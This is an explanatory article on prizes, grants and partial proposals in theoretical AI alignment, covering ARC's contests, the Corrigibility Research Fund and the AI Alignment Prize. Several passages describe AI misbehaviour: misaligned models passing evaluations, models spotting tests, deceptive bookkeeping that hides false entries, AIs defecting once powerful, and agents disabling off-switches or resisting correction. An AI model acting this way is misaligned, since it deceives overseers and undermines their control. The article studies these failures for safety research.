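# Research prizes and published partial proposals in theoretical AI alignment

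## Theoretical alignment, research prizes and unfinished proposals

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and keep doing it as they become more capable. Theoretical alignment is the part of the field that uses argument, definition and proof, often to study systems that nobody has built yet. Since 2017, funders and research groups have offered prizes for ideas in theoretical alignment. Many researchers also publish their proposals before finishing them. A proposal is a method or argument offered as a full or partial answer to an alignment problem. Both practices are based on the hope that outsiders will see something the specialists missed, but outsiders may instead respond with many ideas the specialists have already considered.

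Alignment can fail in at least two ways, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls specification and generalisation. Designers can state the wrong goal, as when they reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera sees no dirt and the robot learns to face the wall. They can also state the right goal but get a system that learned a different one, because both goals led to the same behaviour in every training situation. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the companies that build the most capable models still lack a clear method for training a model to reliably pursue the goals they intend.

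### Why some of the work happens on paper

Engineers usually find out whether something is safe by building and testing it. Alignment researchers also run many tests, but some of the failures they fear would occur in systems more capable than any that exist, and tests of today's models provide only indirect evidence about those failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also reports that models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. For example, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models such as "Hacker-Opus", which researchers had deliberately misaligned.

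Rare failures would be a problem even if no model ever recognised a test. If a system fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ independent test runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np}$. The talk *Low probability estimation* uses a budget of a billion runs as its example. If a failure occurs once in ten billion inputs, $np$ is 0.1 and the testers have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If the system then handles a hundred billion requests, it should fail about ten times. This calculation assumes that the inputs in use resemble the test inputs. When they don't, the probability of failure can rise a lot, which is the main reason the talk gives for estimating such small probabilities.

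Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes the task as proving a negative. Researchers have to show with very high confidence that no unacceptable failure will occur, and they cannot test this by running the system until it fails, because that failure might be catastrophic. Aircraft designers face a similar problem and work to a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Navaie concedes that alignment lacks the accident statistics and well-understood failure modes that aircraft designers have.

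One response is to ask whether there is any plausible way for a system to go badly wrong, rather than what it will probably do. Paul Christiano, who now directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this approach in *My research methodology* (2021). He looks for a training method about which he cannot tell any plausible story that ends with an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. He admits that this standard may be impossible to meet, but he likes it partly because thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than working out how the method behaves in practice. It also lets him focus on extreme toy cases and reach results that do not depend on a forecast of what future AI will look like.

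Many people doubt the value of the stories because they involve neural networks that no real training run would produce, such as one that simulates physics at a low level. Christiano replies that a method which fails for simple reasoning is unlikely to work for complicated reasoning, because he has seen no method that benefits from the complexity. Both sides have a fair point, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) sensibly treats worst-case analysis as suited to claims of general safety, since a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases too. A method that fails the analysis may still succeed in some restricted setting.

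In 2025, the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, took a middle position because it thought that tests on current models might be too weak and full formal verification too hard. It looks for proofs that a training process will meet its specification given enough resources, such as good human data and training time. Such a proof would usually leave a small error rate, ε. In standard learning theory, these errors are spread randomly over the inputs, but a sufficiently advanced model might control where they fall. Even an error rate of one in a thousand would not be reassuring if the model failed on the most important case.

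The value of this work depends on how long other methods keep working. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) guesses a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and argues that people can do some of the thinking for that case in advance. In 2021 he gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming. These are the guesses of one person who has chosen to do this work, and even on his figures theory is a backup plan.

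### A proposal, a counterexample and a repair

In an invented example of this work, a company wants an AI model to do its bookkeeping and never conceal a loss. Someone proposes having a human auditor read the accounts every month and lowering the model's score in training for each false entry the auditor finds.

Now suppose that the model has come to understand accounting better than the auditor does, and that the only false entries it makes are of kinds the auditor cannot recognise. The auditor finds nothing, so the model gets the same score as an honest model would. Since training acts only through the score, it does not favour the honest model over this one. This is a counterexample, meaning a case consistent with the problem's assumptions in which the proposal fails, whether or not anyone can show that the case is likely.

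The proposer then revises the proposal. The company trains a second model to search the accounts, and raises that model's score each time it convinces the auditor that an entry is false. This handles the first counterexample, provided that the second model is as good at accounting as the first and can explain what it finds. The next counterexample will target that condition. An entry may be false only in light of ten thousand other transactions, with no explanation short enough for an auditor to follow. Training does not reward the second model for reporting such an entry, so a third version of the proposal has to handle this case.

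Counterexamples can also fail and be repaired. Christiano describes attacking a method that searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that still predicts the data. In his first counterexample, the AI simulates the world atom by atom and reads its data straight off the simulation, so it never needs the higher-level concepts people care about. This was impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of physics that has to include the computer itself. He then weakened the story so that the AI's concepts only had to be lower-level than human ones, or simply alien, and the difficulty came back. If nobody can find a failure, Christiano's next step is to describe the method in more detail, which usually makes a failure easier to find. If a precise method still survives, the next step is to build it and try it.

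### Ways of paying, and publishing with gaps

A judged prize goes to the entries that judges consider best. A score prize depends on a number computed from each entry by fixed rules. A retroactive prize rewards already published work, and nobody applies for it. A bounty offers a stated payment to whoever completes a stated task, such as finding a flaw in a particular argument. A grant pays for work in advance, based on a plan; UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, for instance, offered up to £1 million. Organisers can combine these types. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) promises one prize for the best-performing algorithm and another for the organisers' favourite algorithmic idea in a written report.

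A published partial proposal describes a method with known gaps so that other people can attack the method or fill the gaps. One example is the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one researcher's own views. It relies throughout on the word "mechanistic" and says that ARC has no clear definition of it. It also expresses hope for a tool that would detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but reports that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture. UK AISI's alignment team deliberately leaves gaps in its "safety case sketches", which outline the full argument that a system is safe. The team marks these gaps so that specialists in, say, complexity theory can work on one without mastering the whole argument.

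Some partial proposals are much smaller. *Prizes for ELK proposals* announced ARC's 2022 contest on getting a model to report its latent knowledge. In the discussion below it, one reader posted two "hand-wavy" stubs. ARC had already told the reader that existing counterexamples broadly covered them, but the reader wanted ARC to explain publicly why they did not qualify.

### Three senses of "new"

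People often praise a contest for producing new ideas or dismiss it for producing none, but "new" can mean three things. An idea can be new to the organisers, meaning that they had not thought of it. It can be new to the field, meaning that nobody had published or circulated it. Or it can be a counterfactual contribution, meaning that without the contest it would have come later or not at all.

In a contest on the bookkeeping problem, an entrant might submit the idea of the second model, which the organiser has never seen before. If a paper described the same scheme five years earlier, the idea is new to the organiser but not to the field. The idea might instead be new to the field too, but if the entrant had a draft almost ready and would have posted it the following week anyway, the prize brought it forward by a few days at most.

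The first sense is the easiest to check, because the organiser can say what was new to them. It is also the weakest evidence, because it depends on how much the organiser had already considered, and often on their memory. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) reported that several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, and that most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered. To find out what was new to the field, someone would also have to search the literature, which in alignment includes forum comments, shared drafts and conversations.

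Counterfactual contribution is even harder to judge, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the contest. The best clue is often convergence, when several people arrive independently at the same approach. Suppose that ten others are working on a problem and that each has a one-in-five chance of reaching a given idea within a year. If their chances are independent, the probability that none of them reaches it is $0.8^{10}$, about 11 per cent, so the person who got there first probably saved the field less than a year. If five entrants in a contest have the same idea, any one of them was dispensable, but the contest may still have mattered, since all five may have started thinking about the problem because of the prize.

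An organiser may also want something other than new ideas. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that a major purpose of the contest was to support people until they understood the problem well enough to contribute, and that it was not trying to reward only ideas that were new to ARC. In 2026 ARC described its earlier prizes as either more pedagogical than the new one or less central to its agenda. A contest meant to teach can succeed even if no entry is new in any of the three senses, if some entrants go on to do research they would not otherwise have done. That research is also a counterfactual contribution, though it takes years to appear. The same three questions apply to every contest in the following sections, along with the question of what its organisers wanted to achieve.

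### Why entries are hard to judge

Theoretical alignment often has no agreed standard comparable to that of a mathematics prize, where judges can check whether a proof is correct, often by computer. According to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems, many useful arguments about AI systems are likely to be informal or probabilistic rather than watertight proofs. One of the listed problems is how to make such arguments checkable by machine.

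Part of the reason, according to Christiano, is that nobody can write down every fact about a world in which an AI deceives its owners, whereas a computer scientist who says that an algorithm runs slowly on a certain graph can list every vertex and edge. Two competent judges can therefore disagree about whether a counterexample is plausible, and no calculation can settle the disagreement. Christiano takes some encouragement from cryptography, whose founders at first told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions such as semantic security (roughly, that an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no usable information about its contents). Alignment may be at the same early stage, or it may just be a vaguer subject.

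The Alignment Research Center said after its 2022 contest that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, that its standards had differed slightly between the first and second halves, and that failing to win was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value. Judges also cannot rely much on checks by others. Navaie reviewed ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a small pilot with a single coder, and the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs up to about 28 per cent. None of the four sub-fields sampled was theoretical alignment. Still, it would be surprising if theorists had much better habits of checking, given how much of their work appears as blog posts.

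A judge who has confirmed that a theorem is correct still has to decide whether it matters. *ARC's research agenda* (2026), by a postdoctoral researcher in mathematics who is moving into AI safety, separates the question of whether a research programme contains tractable mathematics from the question of whether its success would matter. The answers can differ. For example, someone could prove flawlessly that the second bookkeeping model catches every false entry that has a one-page explanation, and the company would still be exposed to all the false entries that don't have one.

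A failed proposal can also deserve a prize. The second bookkeeping model does not solve the company's problem, but its failure shows that the difficulty lies in false entries whose explanation no auditor can follow. If the same type of story defeats every known method, Christiano would try to combine the stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which he counts as a second kind of victory. Studying the stories may also reveal an extra assumption about the world that would make the problem solvable. The Alignment Research Center therefore offered money for novel counterexamples and for clarifying the problem, as well as for proposals that survived. Its judges then had to weigh good demonstrations that an approach fails against methods that had survived, perhaps only because nobody had yet tried hard to break them.

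## Choosing between a prize, a grant and an award for past work

A funder has to decide how to pay for the work before anyone can judge entries. That decision determines who picks the method and who loses time or money when an idea fails, as most ideas in theoretical alignment do.

### Who takes the risk

With a grant, the funder takes most of the risk, because researchers keep the money even if the idea turns out to be wrong. Researchers usually propose the method themselves, but the funder has to find the written plan convincing, so an approach that sounds strange in a short plan may never be tried.

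An inducement prize is announced before the work is done. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) is a dataset of such contests, and distinguishes them from honours for past achievement like the Nobel Prize. The organiser chooses the problem and usually fixes the criteria beforehand, and entrants can try any method they like. Entrants are paid for their time only if they win, and most don't.

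A retroactive prize gives researchers more freedom but less security, because they choose both the problem and the method and often finish before anyone has offered to pay. The funder can read the work before spending anything, so its main risk is misjudging the work.

Theory seems well suited to prizes because it needs little equipment. Anyone can look for a counterexample with a notebook, whereas an experiment on a large model requires computing power that somebody has to buy first. But entrants still need money to live on while they work. One observer of the AI Alignment Prize, an earlier essay contest, concluded from 16 awards that every winner either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to do so for the prize. The observer had a job and hadn't entered because they expected a winning entry to take about a month.

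An announced prize makes most sense when the organiser can state a problem precisely but doesn't know who might solve it. A grant is better for work that takes years, or for someone who would have to leave a job to do it. An award for past work is attractive when nobody could have written the criteria in advance. This is common in alignment, where the result researchers are looking for is often a good definition.

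Funders can also combine these forms. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, for research on how AI systems treat one another, has a deadline of 1 May 2027. It offers three prizes, including a first prize of $20,000, and promises follow-on funding. Entrants take the risk at first, and the organiser takes on some of it after seeing what they can do.

### Do more entrants produce better ideas?

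The best evidence on this comes from commercial contests. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) studied 9,661 contests on TopCoder, where programmers compete to solve the same software problem. They found that each extra competitor lowers everyone else's chance of winning, so people try less hard, but also adds another chance that somebody will produce an exceptionally good solution.

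The effect of adding competitors depended on how uncertain the problem was, judged by how many fields of knowledge it drew on. More competitors improved the best result on the more uncertain problems, partly because extra rivals discouraged people less. The loss of effort mattered more on the more predictable problems.

Problems in theoretical alignment must be highly uncertain, so the study supports using large, open contests for them. However, TopCoder could score its entries by running them, so each extra entry took almost no effort to evaluate. In a judged prize, someone has to read every entry and may miss a good idea in a badly written one.

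Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, analysed 166 scientific challenges involving more than 12,000 scientists on InnoCentive, a website where companies post research problems from their own laboratories. Reviewers assessed the solutions without knowing who had sent them. Solvers were more likely to win when the problem was further from their own field. Women also did significantly better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to women's position outside the inner circle of the scientific establishment. In both cases, they argue, people at the margin bring different perspectives and ways of searching for solutions.

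This result is encouraging for anyone hoping that a chemist or an economist will see what alignment specialists have missed, but it doesn't mean that a randomly chosen outsider would beat an expert. The solvers chose their own problems, and an outsider who submits a solution has probably noticed a connection to something they already know. The companies also posted problems that a stranger could understand from a written description, whereas a newcomer to alignment may need weeks to learn why the obvious answers fail.

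### Counting approaches instead of entries

A simple calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose that a contest gets 197 entries, the number of proposals that the Alignment Research Center received for its 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose also that each entry has a 1 per cent chance, independent of the others, of containing an idea new to the field. The chance that at least one entry contains a new idea is

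$$1 - 0.99^{197} \approx 0.86.$$

Now suppose that the 197 entries amount to only ten independent approaches, and that all the entries taking the same approach succeed or fail together. The chance drops to

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.10.$$

The judges have just as much to read in both cases. The 1 per cent and the ten approaches are invented figures, but the example shows that the number of entries is a poor guide to what a contest is likely to find.

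An eleventh approach with the same 1 per cent chance would raise the overall chance of success only to about 10.5 per cent, but if an outsider's approach had a 10 per cent chance, it would raise the overall chance to about 19 per cent. So if Jeppesen and Lakhani's finding carries over to alignment, an organiser might do better to advertise in a few distant fields than to attract another hundred readers of the same forum.

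The model assumes that people try equally hard however many rivals they have. If the number of independent entries doubled to 394 and reduced effort halved each entry's chance to 0.5 per cent, the overall chance would still be about 86 per cent, and the organiser would have twice as much to read for no benefit. The model also assumes that judges recognise every new idea. If they recognised only half, the overall chance would fall from about 86 to 63 per cent.

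The ten-approach version is too pessimistic in one respect, because two entries with the same general approach can differ in a detail that turns out to matter. The model also assigns equal value to all new ideas, including those that somebody would have published the following month without a contest.

### The Corrigibility Research Fund's prizes

The Corrigibility Research Fund, started in 2026, offers both retroactive prizes and grants, so the same person could use both. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to that goal. Most goals aren't corrigible, because an AI will usually achieve its current goal better if nobody changes it.

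Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), manages the fund as a volunteer. The money came from Peter McCluskey, a long-time donor to alignment work. The non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure holds the money and has the final say on each award. The plan for 2026 was to give away at least $200,000, about half as grants and half as prizes for work done that year. Harms cannot give money to himself, his family or anyone at MIRI.

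Harms gave several reasons for relying so much on prizes. Finished work is easier to judge than a plan, and researchers don't have to spend time on applications. A prize also draws attention to good work, and it may buy more effort per dollar than a grant by getting many people to consider whether they have an idea that might win. Anyone can send Harms a suggestion.

In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) reports awarding $27,000 in July and another $48,000 on 30 September. About two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams shared the $75,000, an average of around $6,000 per team. Harms describes the awards as more ad hoc than he would like and asks readers not to take the exact sums too seriously.

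Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto received $14,000 for *Corrigibility Transformation*. Harms thought none of the past year's publications was a huge leap in understanding corrigibility, but that this paper was perhaps the clearest advance. According to its abstract for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, earlier research had not specified goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, but Hudson's method turns nearly any goal into a corrigible version without reducing performance.

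Hudson's method changes what an AI gains by resisting changes to its goal. For example, a delivery robot might expect a reward of 10 if it keeps its current goal all day, but only 4 if its operators change the goal at noon. An ordinary reward-seeking robot would give up any reward below 6 to stop them. Under Hudson's method, the AI predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent changes without giving up any reward, and this prediction sets its reward for accepting a change. The robot then gets credit for 10 either way, so it gains nothing by blocking the operators and loses whatever effort it spends trying.

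Harms deliberately passed over some of the people who had contributed most to the subject, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. Because he had so little money to give, he preferred researchers who were clearly working on corrigibility at the time and hadn't already "made it". This is a sensible way to spend a small budget if the aim is to influence what people do next, but it means the prizes don't rank contributions to the field.

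Even without the famous names, a judge of past work has to compare very different things. Hudson's paper is mostly theory. *Agents Gone ROGUE*, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a benchmark that gives AI agents ordinary computer tasks in which finishing the job conflicts with staying open to human correction. The two can't be scored on a common scale, so a funder who wants both kinds of work has to rely on taste.

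Some people think the fund shouldn't encourage this research at all. In the comments on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, one reader argues that an AI which accepts human correction is only as safe as the humans in charge, who might order an automated army to seize power. The reader sees no sign that humanity will solve that problem in time, so considers public work on corrigibility harmful. Someone replied that some of the retroactive prize money went to a critic of corrigibility. A retroactive prize makes it easy to reward critics, because the funder doesn't need to have asked for a good objection in advance.

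Harms hoped to award more than $60,000 in December. According to the fund's announcement, the awards were due in the middle of the month, so they were still to come on 5 December 2026.

### How the fund chose its grants

The first grant round closed on 23 August 2026. Over 100 people and organisations applied, asking for about $2.5 million in total, and the median request was $25,000. Harms had between $50,000 and $150,000 to spend, and funded eight applications for a total of $132,000, about 5 per cent of the amount requested.

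| Recipient | Grant | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Kahn | $35,000 | A benchmark of corrigible behaviour, and training open models to have corrigibility as their only goal |
| Jared Glover | $20,000 | Mapping how language models represent corrigibility internally |
| Florian Dietz | $20,000 | A separate channel through which a model can flag its own misbehaviour |
| Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu | $20,000 | A formal definition of corrigibility, with computer-checked proofs |
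| Rubi Hudson | $20,000 | Principled Agents, a new alignment research group |
| Alfaxad Eyembe | $12,500 | Games that explore how people correct an AI |
| Ben Saudek | $3,000 | Training an open model to be corrigible |
| Nick R. | $1,500 | A pilot study of an AI overriding people's decisions for their own good |

Harms read every application and initially rated about 75 per cent of them as not promising, 15 per cent as promising and 10 per cent as very promising. He then gave 93 of them, one at a time, to Anthropic's model Claude with a draft of his selection principles, and asked it to rate each one and explain the rating. Claude's ratings matched his 73 per cent of the time. Harms pointed out that this is less impressive than it sounds, because rating every application "not promising" would have matched his ratings more often.

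The disagreements were more useful. In about a fifth of cases, only one of Harms and Claude saw promise, and after a second look Harms agreed with Claude in most of these. He also held video calls with a few finalists he was unsure about. In the end he relied on an overall impression rather than a formula.

Much of that impression was about the applicant. Harms gave weight to a record of caring about alignment, but worried that this would favour people who were already well known. He liked small requests and distrusted applications that an AI had obviously written. He also thought that drawing someone into alignment for the rest of their career could matter far more than the project. An announced prize for the best entry could not directly reward that potential.

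The grants gave Harms a good deal of influence over the research. Glover, Eyembe, and Wang and Liu all revised their proposals after talking to him, and he had found Wang and Liu's first version marginal. This probably improved the projects, but it also brought them closer to one funder's idea of corrigibility. Harms said openly that he thought there was a good chance many of the less established grantees wouldn't deliver much of importance.

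Many of the 100 applications resembled one another, and Harms was most excited by those outside the big clusters. A lot of applicants wanted to test whether current language models behave incorrigibly, which he considered easy and not very interesting. Almost nobody proposed philosophical work or a mathematical definition, although he would have welcomed both. The fund may have discouraged such proposals by warning in its announcement that it was unlikely to support theory too esoteric for someone like Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk.

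### What a retroactive prize can motivate

A retroactive prize cannot cause the work it rewards unless the researcher expected something like it. Hudson's paper appeared in October 2025, before the fund existed, so the $14,000 did not help produce it. The fund had promised its 2026 prizes for work done in 2026, but Harms extended them to the previous few years. This was generous to people who had worked without the prospect of a prize, but it bought less new research in the short run.

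The money can still pay for a winner's next few months of work, and it may lead other funders to take that person seriously. It can also give other researchers reason to expect that similar work will be rewarded. Harms wants the prizes to become regular, predictable and large enough for researchers to aim at them year after year, but the fund is not guaranteed to continue beyond 2026.

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to spend two months on corrigibility. They see a 50 per cent chance that the fund will still be giving prizes when the work is ready and, if it is, a 25 per cent chance of winning an average award of $6,000. The expected payment is $0.5 \times 0.25 \times \$6{,}000 = \$750$. That might persuade someone who already wanted to do the work, but hardly anyone would give up a salary for it. Making the fund permanent would double the expected payment without increasing the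 size of any prize.

The judge also has to notice the work. Harms admitted that he missed Hudson's paper when it came out, even though he specialises in the subject. He found it in time to give it a prize, but a less conspicuous paper by a researcher with fewer connections might be overlooked. Letting people suggest work, including their own, reduces this problem but brings back a small application.

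Investors could take over some of the researchers' risk by paying them now for a share of any later prize, an arrangement the fund encourages. But in the example above, an investor who wanted to break even could offer only $750 for the whole of any prize, so such deals would need larger and more dependable awards.

People have disagreed for years about whether a prize should favour work that wouldn't have been done without it. In a discussion of an earlier alignment prize, one participant saw little point in giving money to a 67-page paper that was already in progress. The opposing view was that a prize would ideally reward both usefulness and counterfactual contribution, but that selecting for counterfactual contribution would have strange side effects, so it was better to reward quality alone. The second view seems right for a small fund, because a rule against work already under way would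 encourage people to hide their drafts and the organiser couldn't enforce it.

### Prizes beside large grants

These prizes are far smaller than the largest grant programmes. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI runs with international partners, started in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. This total is more than a hundred times the Corrigibility Research Fund's planned budget for 2026.

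The first round received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. UK AISI funded 60 of these, about 7 per cent of all applications.

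Several of these projects would be hard to support with a prize. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce. They plan to test it at a meaningful scale, and few people would buy that much computing in the hope of winning a prize. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a whole AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

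Grants, like prizes, can bring in outsiders. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT have a grant to apply the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI. One of their questions is how to use designers' ability to make an AI system forget things. But both are eminent professors, and an unknown person with an equally good idea might have found it harder to pass a test of team capability. A prize judged without names is better for that person if they can afford to finish the work.

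A funder with £27 million could reasonably spend most of it on grants and a little on prizes. Prizes help find people whom grant reviewers would overlook, and grants are the obvious way to keep those people working. The Corrigibility Research Fund planned the opposite order, with grants to start projects and retroactive prizes for those that turned out well. In Hudson's case a finished paper came first, and a prize and a grant followed within the same year.

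### The cost to people who win nothing

Prizes are often criticised for getting work from many people and paying only a few of them. The AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions and gave money to 12. Grants turn away just as large a share of people, since both the Corrigibility Research Fund and the Alignment Project rejected more than 90 per cent of their applicants. But unsuccessful prize entrants have already done more work than unsuccessful grant applicants.

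People who lose a contest put in more work than people whose short grant applications fail. If a prize entry takes 40 hours and a short grant application takes three, the 106 unpaid submissions to the AI Alignment Awards would represent 4,240 hours, while 92 unsuccessful applications to the Corrigibility Research Fund would represent 276. The hours per entry are guesses, and the gap would be smaller for a programme like the Alignment Project, which asks shortlisted applicants for a full proposal.

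Oblinger, commenting on the announcement of another alignment competition, argues that prizes reach people whom grants never will. He suspects that for every researcher with full-time funding for AI safety, ten qualified people with new ideas will probably never get it, and that prizes let them take part at little cost to the funder. He adds that part-time work takes longer and would benefit from feedback from full-time researchers. A contest with a short deadline and no feedback would therefore waste much of what these people could offer.

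Oblinger's ratio is a guess, and the 16 awards from the AI Alignment Prize suggest that people with other jobs may find it hard to win even when they are free to enter. Organisers can help by giving smaller prizes for good attempts, as the AI Alignment Awards did with five payments of $1,000, or by asking for a short outline first and paying the most promising entrants to develop it.

Unpaid work isn't necessarily wasted either, because an entrant may learn enough to do better research later or may publish an entry that helps someone else. These benefits are greatest for students and others who wanted to learn the subject anyway, and smallest for an experienced researcher who gives up paid work to enter. Retroactive prizes largely avoid the objection because nobody has to produce anything for them, but researchers must find their own support while they work.

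## Inviting essays and having a panel choose

The simplest judged prize asks people for good writing on alignment and lets a few trusted readers pick the best. The AI Alignment Prize worked this way from November 2017 to December 2018. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it without the backing of an organisation. Paul Christiano paid for it and had the final say on the awards.

### Four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize

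Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for novel ideas about aligning AI that is smarter than people. Entries could be any length and could be technical, philosophical or strategic, but they had to appear online for the first time during the two-month contest. Work on the dangers of existing machine-learning systems did not count. The organisers planned to choose one to five winners, with at least $2,500 for the best entry, and said the judging would be subjective. Authors who entered early could get feedback and improve their work before the deadline.

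These rules left a lot unspecified. One reader asked whether professional alignment researchers should stay out to leave room for newcomers. The organisers replied that they certainly wanted experts. Another reader wondered what chance that left for everyone else, and suggested listing a varied set of existing articles to show what a good entry looked like.

The first round went so well that Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) tripled the prize money and announced another.

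| Round closed | Entries | Awards | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Over 40 | Six, totalling $15,000 | Scott Garrabrant, *Goodhart Taxonomy* ($5,000) |
| April 2018 | 37 | Five, totalling $15,000 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, a long paper on sources of misalignment ($5,000) |
| June 2018 | 12 entrants | Two, totalling $10,000 | Vanessa Kosoy, *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* ($7,500) |
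| December 2018 | 10 | Four, totalling $20,000 | Alexander Turner, on attainable utility preservation, and Abram Demski with Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency* ($7,500 each) |

The awards add up to $60,000, although LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, which gives the same round-by-round figures, puts the total at $50,000. The entry counts are a little rough, since one person could submit several pieces in the early rounds and the organisers sometimes counted several posts as one entry. But that can't explain most of the fall from 37 entries to 12.

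Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) thought that two and a half months might have been too short, so for the fourth round they gave people until the end of the year and asked each person for one entry. Participation fell again. By then the average payout per entry had risen from about $375 to $2,000, and four of the ten entries won something. Entrants couldn't have predicted this because they didn't know how few others would enter.

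Subjective judging let the panel pay for part of an entry. John Maxwell received $2,000 in the first round because the judges found the philosophical ideas around his proposal intriguing, even though they weren't fans of the proposal overall. Three people, Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner, won or shared eight of the 17 awards. They may have been doing the best work, but their repeated wins can't have encouraged beginners.

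### What two of the winners wrote

Garrabrant's post starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. For example, a company that wants a chatbot to give accurate answers might train it to give answers that users rate highly. Garrabrant argued that a measure can fail in this way for at least four different reasons.

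Ratings are partly luck. If a rating $U$ is the accuracy $V$ plus noise $X$, the answers with the highest $U$ tend to have a high $X$ as well as a high $V$. When $V$ and $X$ are independent, normally distributed and have the same variance, an answer rated two points above average is expected to be only one point more accurate than average. Garrabrant called this the regressional case.

In the causal case, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Accurate answers may often be long because careful writers explain more, but padding an answer won't make it accurate. In the extremal case, a relationship that holds for ordinary values no longer holds at extreme ones. Confident answers may usually be more accurate than hesitant ones, yet the most confident answer a model can produce may be nonsense. The adversarial case involves someone who knows about the measure and has a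 different goal, such as a seller who gives top ratings to every answer that recommends their product.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. If noise is the only problem, the company should still choose the answer with the highest rating, but expect it to be less good than it looks. If extreme values are the problem, it should choose an answer whose rating is high but within the range it has seen before. Garrabrant had little to offer against a capable adversary. One of his examples of such an adversary is an AI that does what people want during training and something else once it has enough power. One reader later worked with him on a more formal paper and entered it in the second round, where it didn't win.

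Turner's winning post, *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, deals with side effects. Designers can reward a robot for reaching a door, but they can't list everything it shouldn't break on the way. Turner's method, AUP for short, penalises an AI agent for changing its own ability to achieve other goals, even goals chosen at random. In the version that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested two years later, the agent's reward is

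$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

$R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could then expect to collect if it switched to the $i$-th of $n$ other goals. $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets how severe the penalty is.

Suppose the robot gets 10 for going straight to the door and smashing a vase, and 9 for walking round it. There are two other goals, each worth 5 to the robot if it does nothing. Smashing the vase cuts one of them to 1 and leaves the other alone, so the average change is 2. With $\lambda = 1$, the direct route is worth $10 - 2 = 8$, so the robot walks round the vase. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the direct route is worth $10 - 0.5 = 9.5$, so the robot smashes the vase.

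The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. In one of Turner's tests, an off-switch shuts the agent down after two turns unless the agent disables the switch. The agent can't achieve anything once it is off, so disabling the switch greatly increases its ability to achieve the other goals, and it is penalized for that. In another test, the agent has to reach its goal without stopping a person from eating sushi. This test identifies methods that discourage every change in the world, including changes made by other people.

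Those tests used tiny grid worlds. Turner and colleagues moved to SafeLife, which has much larger and more chaotic worlds, and found that a single randomly generated goal was enough to reduce side effects. On one task the agent earned 11 per cent more reward than an ordinary agent and caused only 39 per cent of the side effects, but on another it removed only a quarter of them. When $\lambda$ was too large, the agent stopped moving. Choosing $\lambda$ is still an open problem, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting it while the system runs to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

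### Would they have written it anyway?

Four of the main winners left some evidence of whether the prize affected their work. Garrabrant wrote in a comment on the first round's results that *Goodhart Taxonomy* had been about a fifth written in his drafts folder for months, and that he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. He also credited the prize with getting him to write in public, which led to his later posts.

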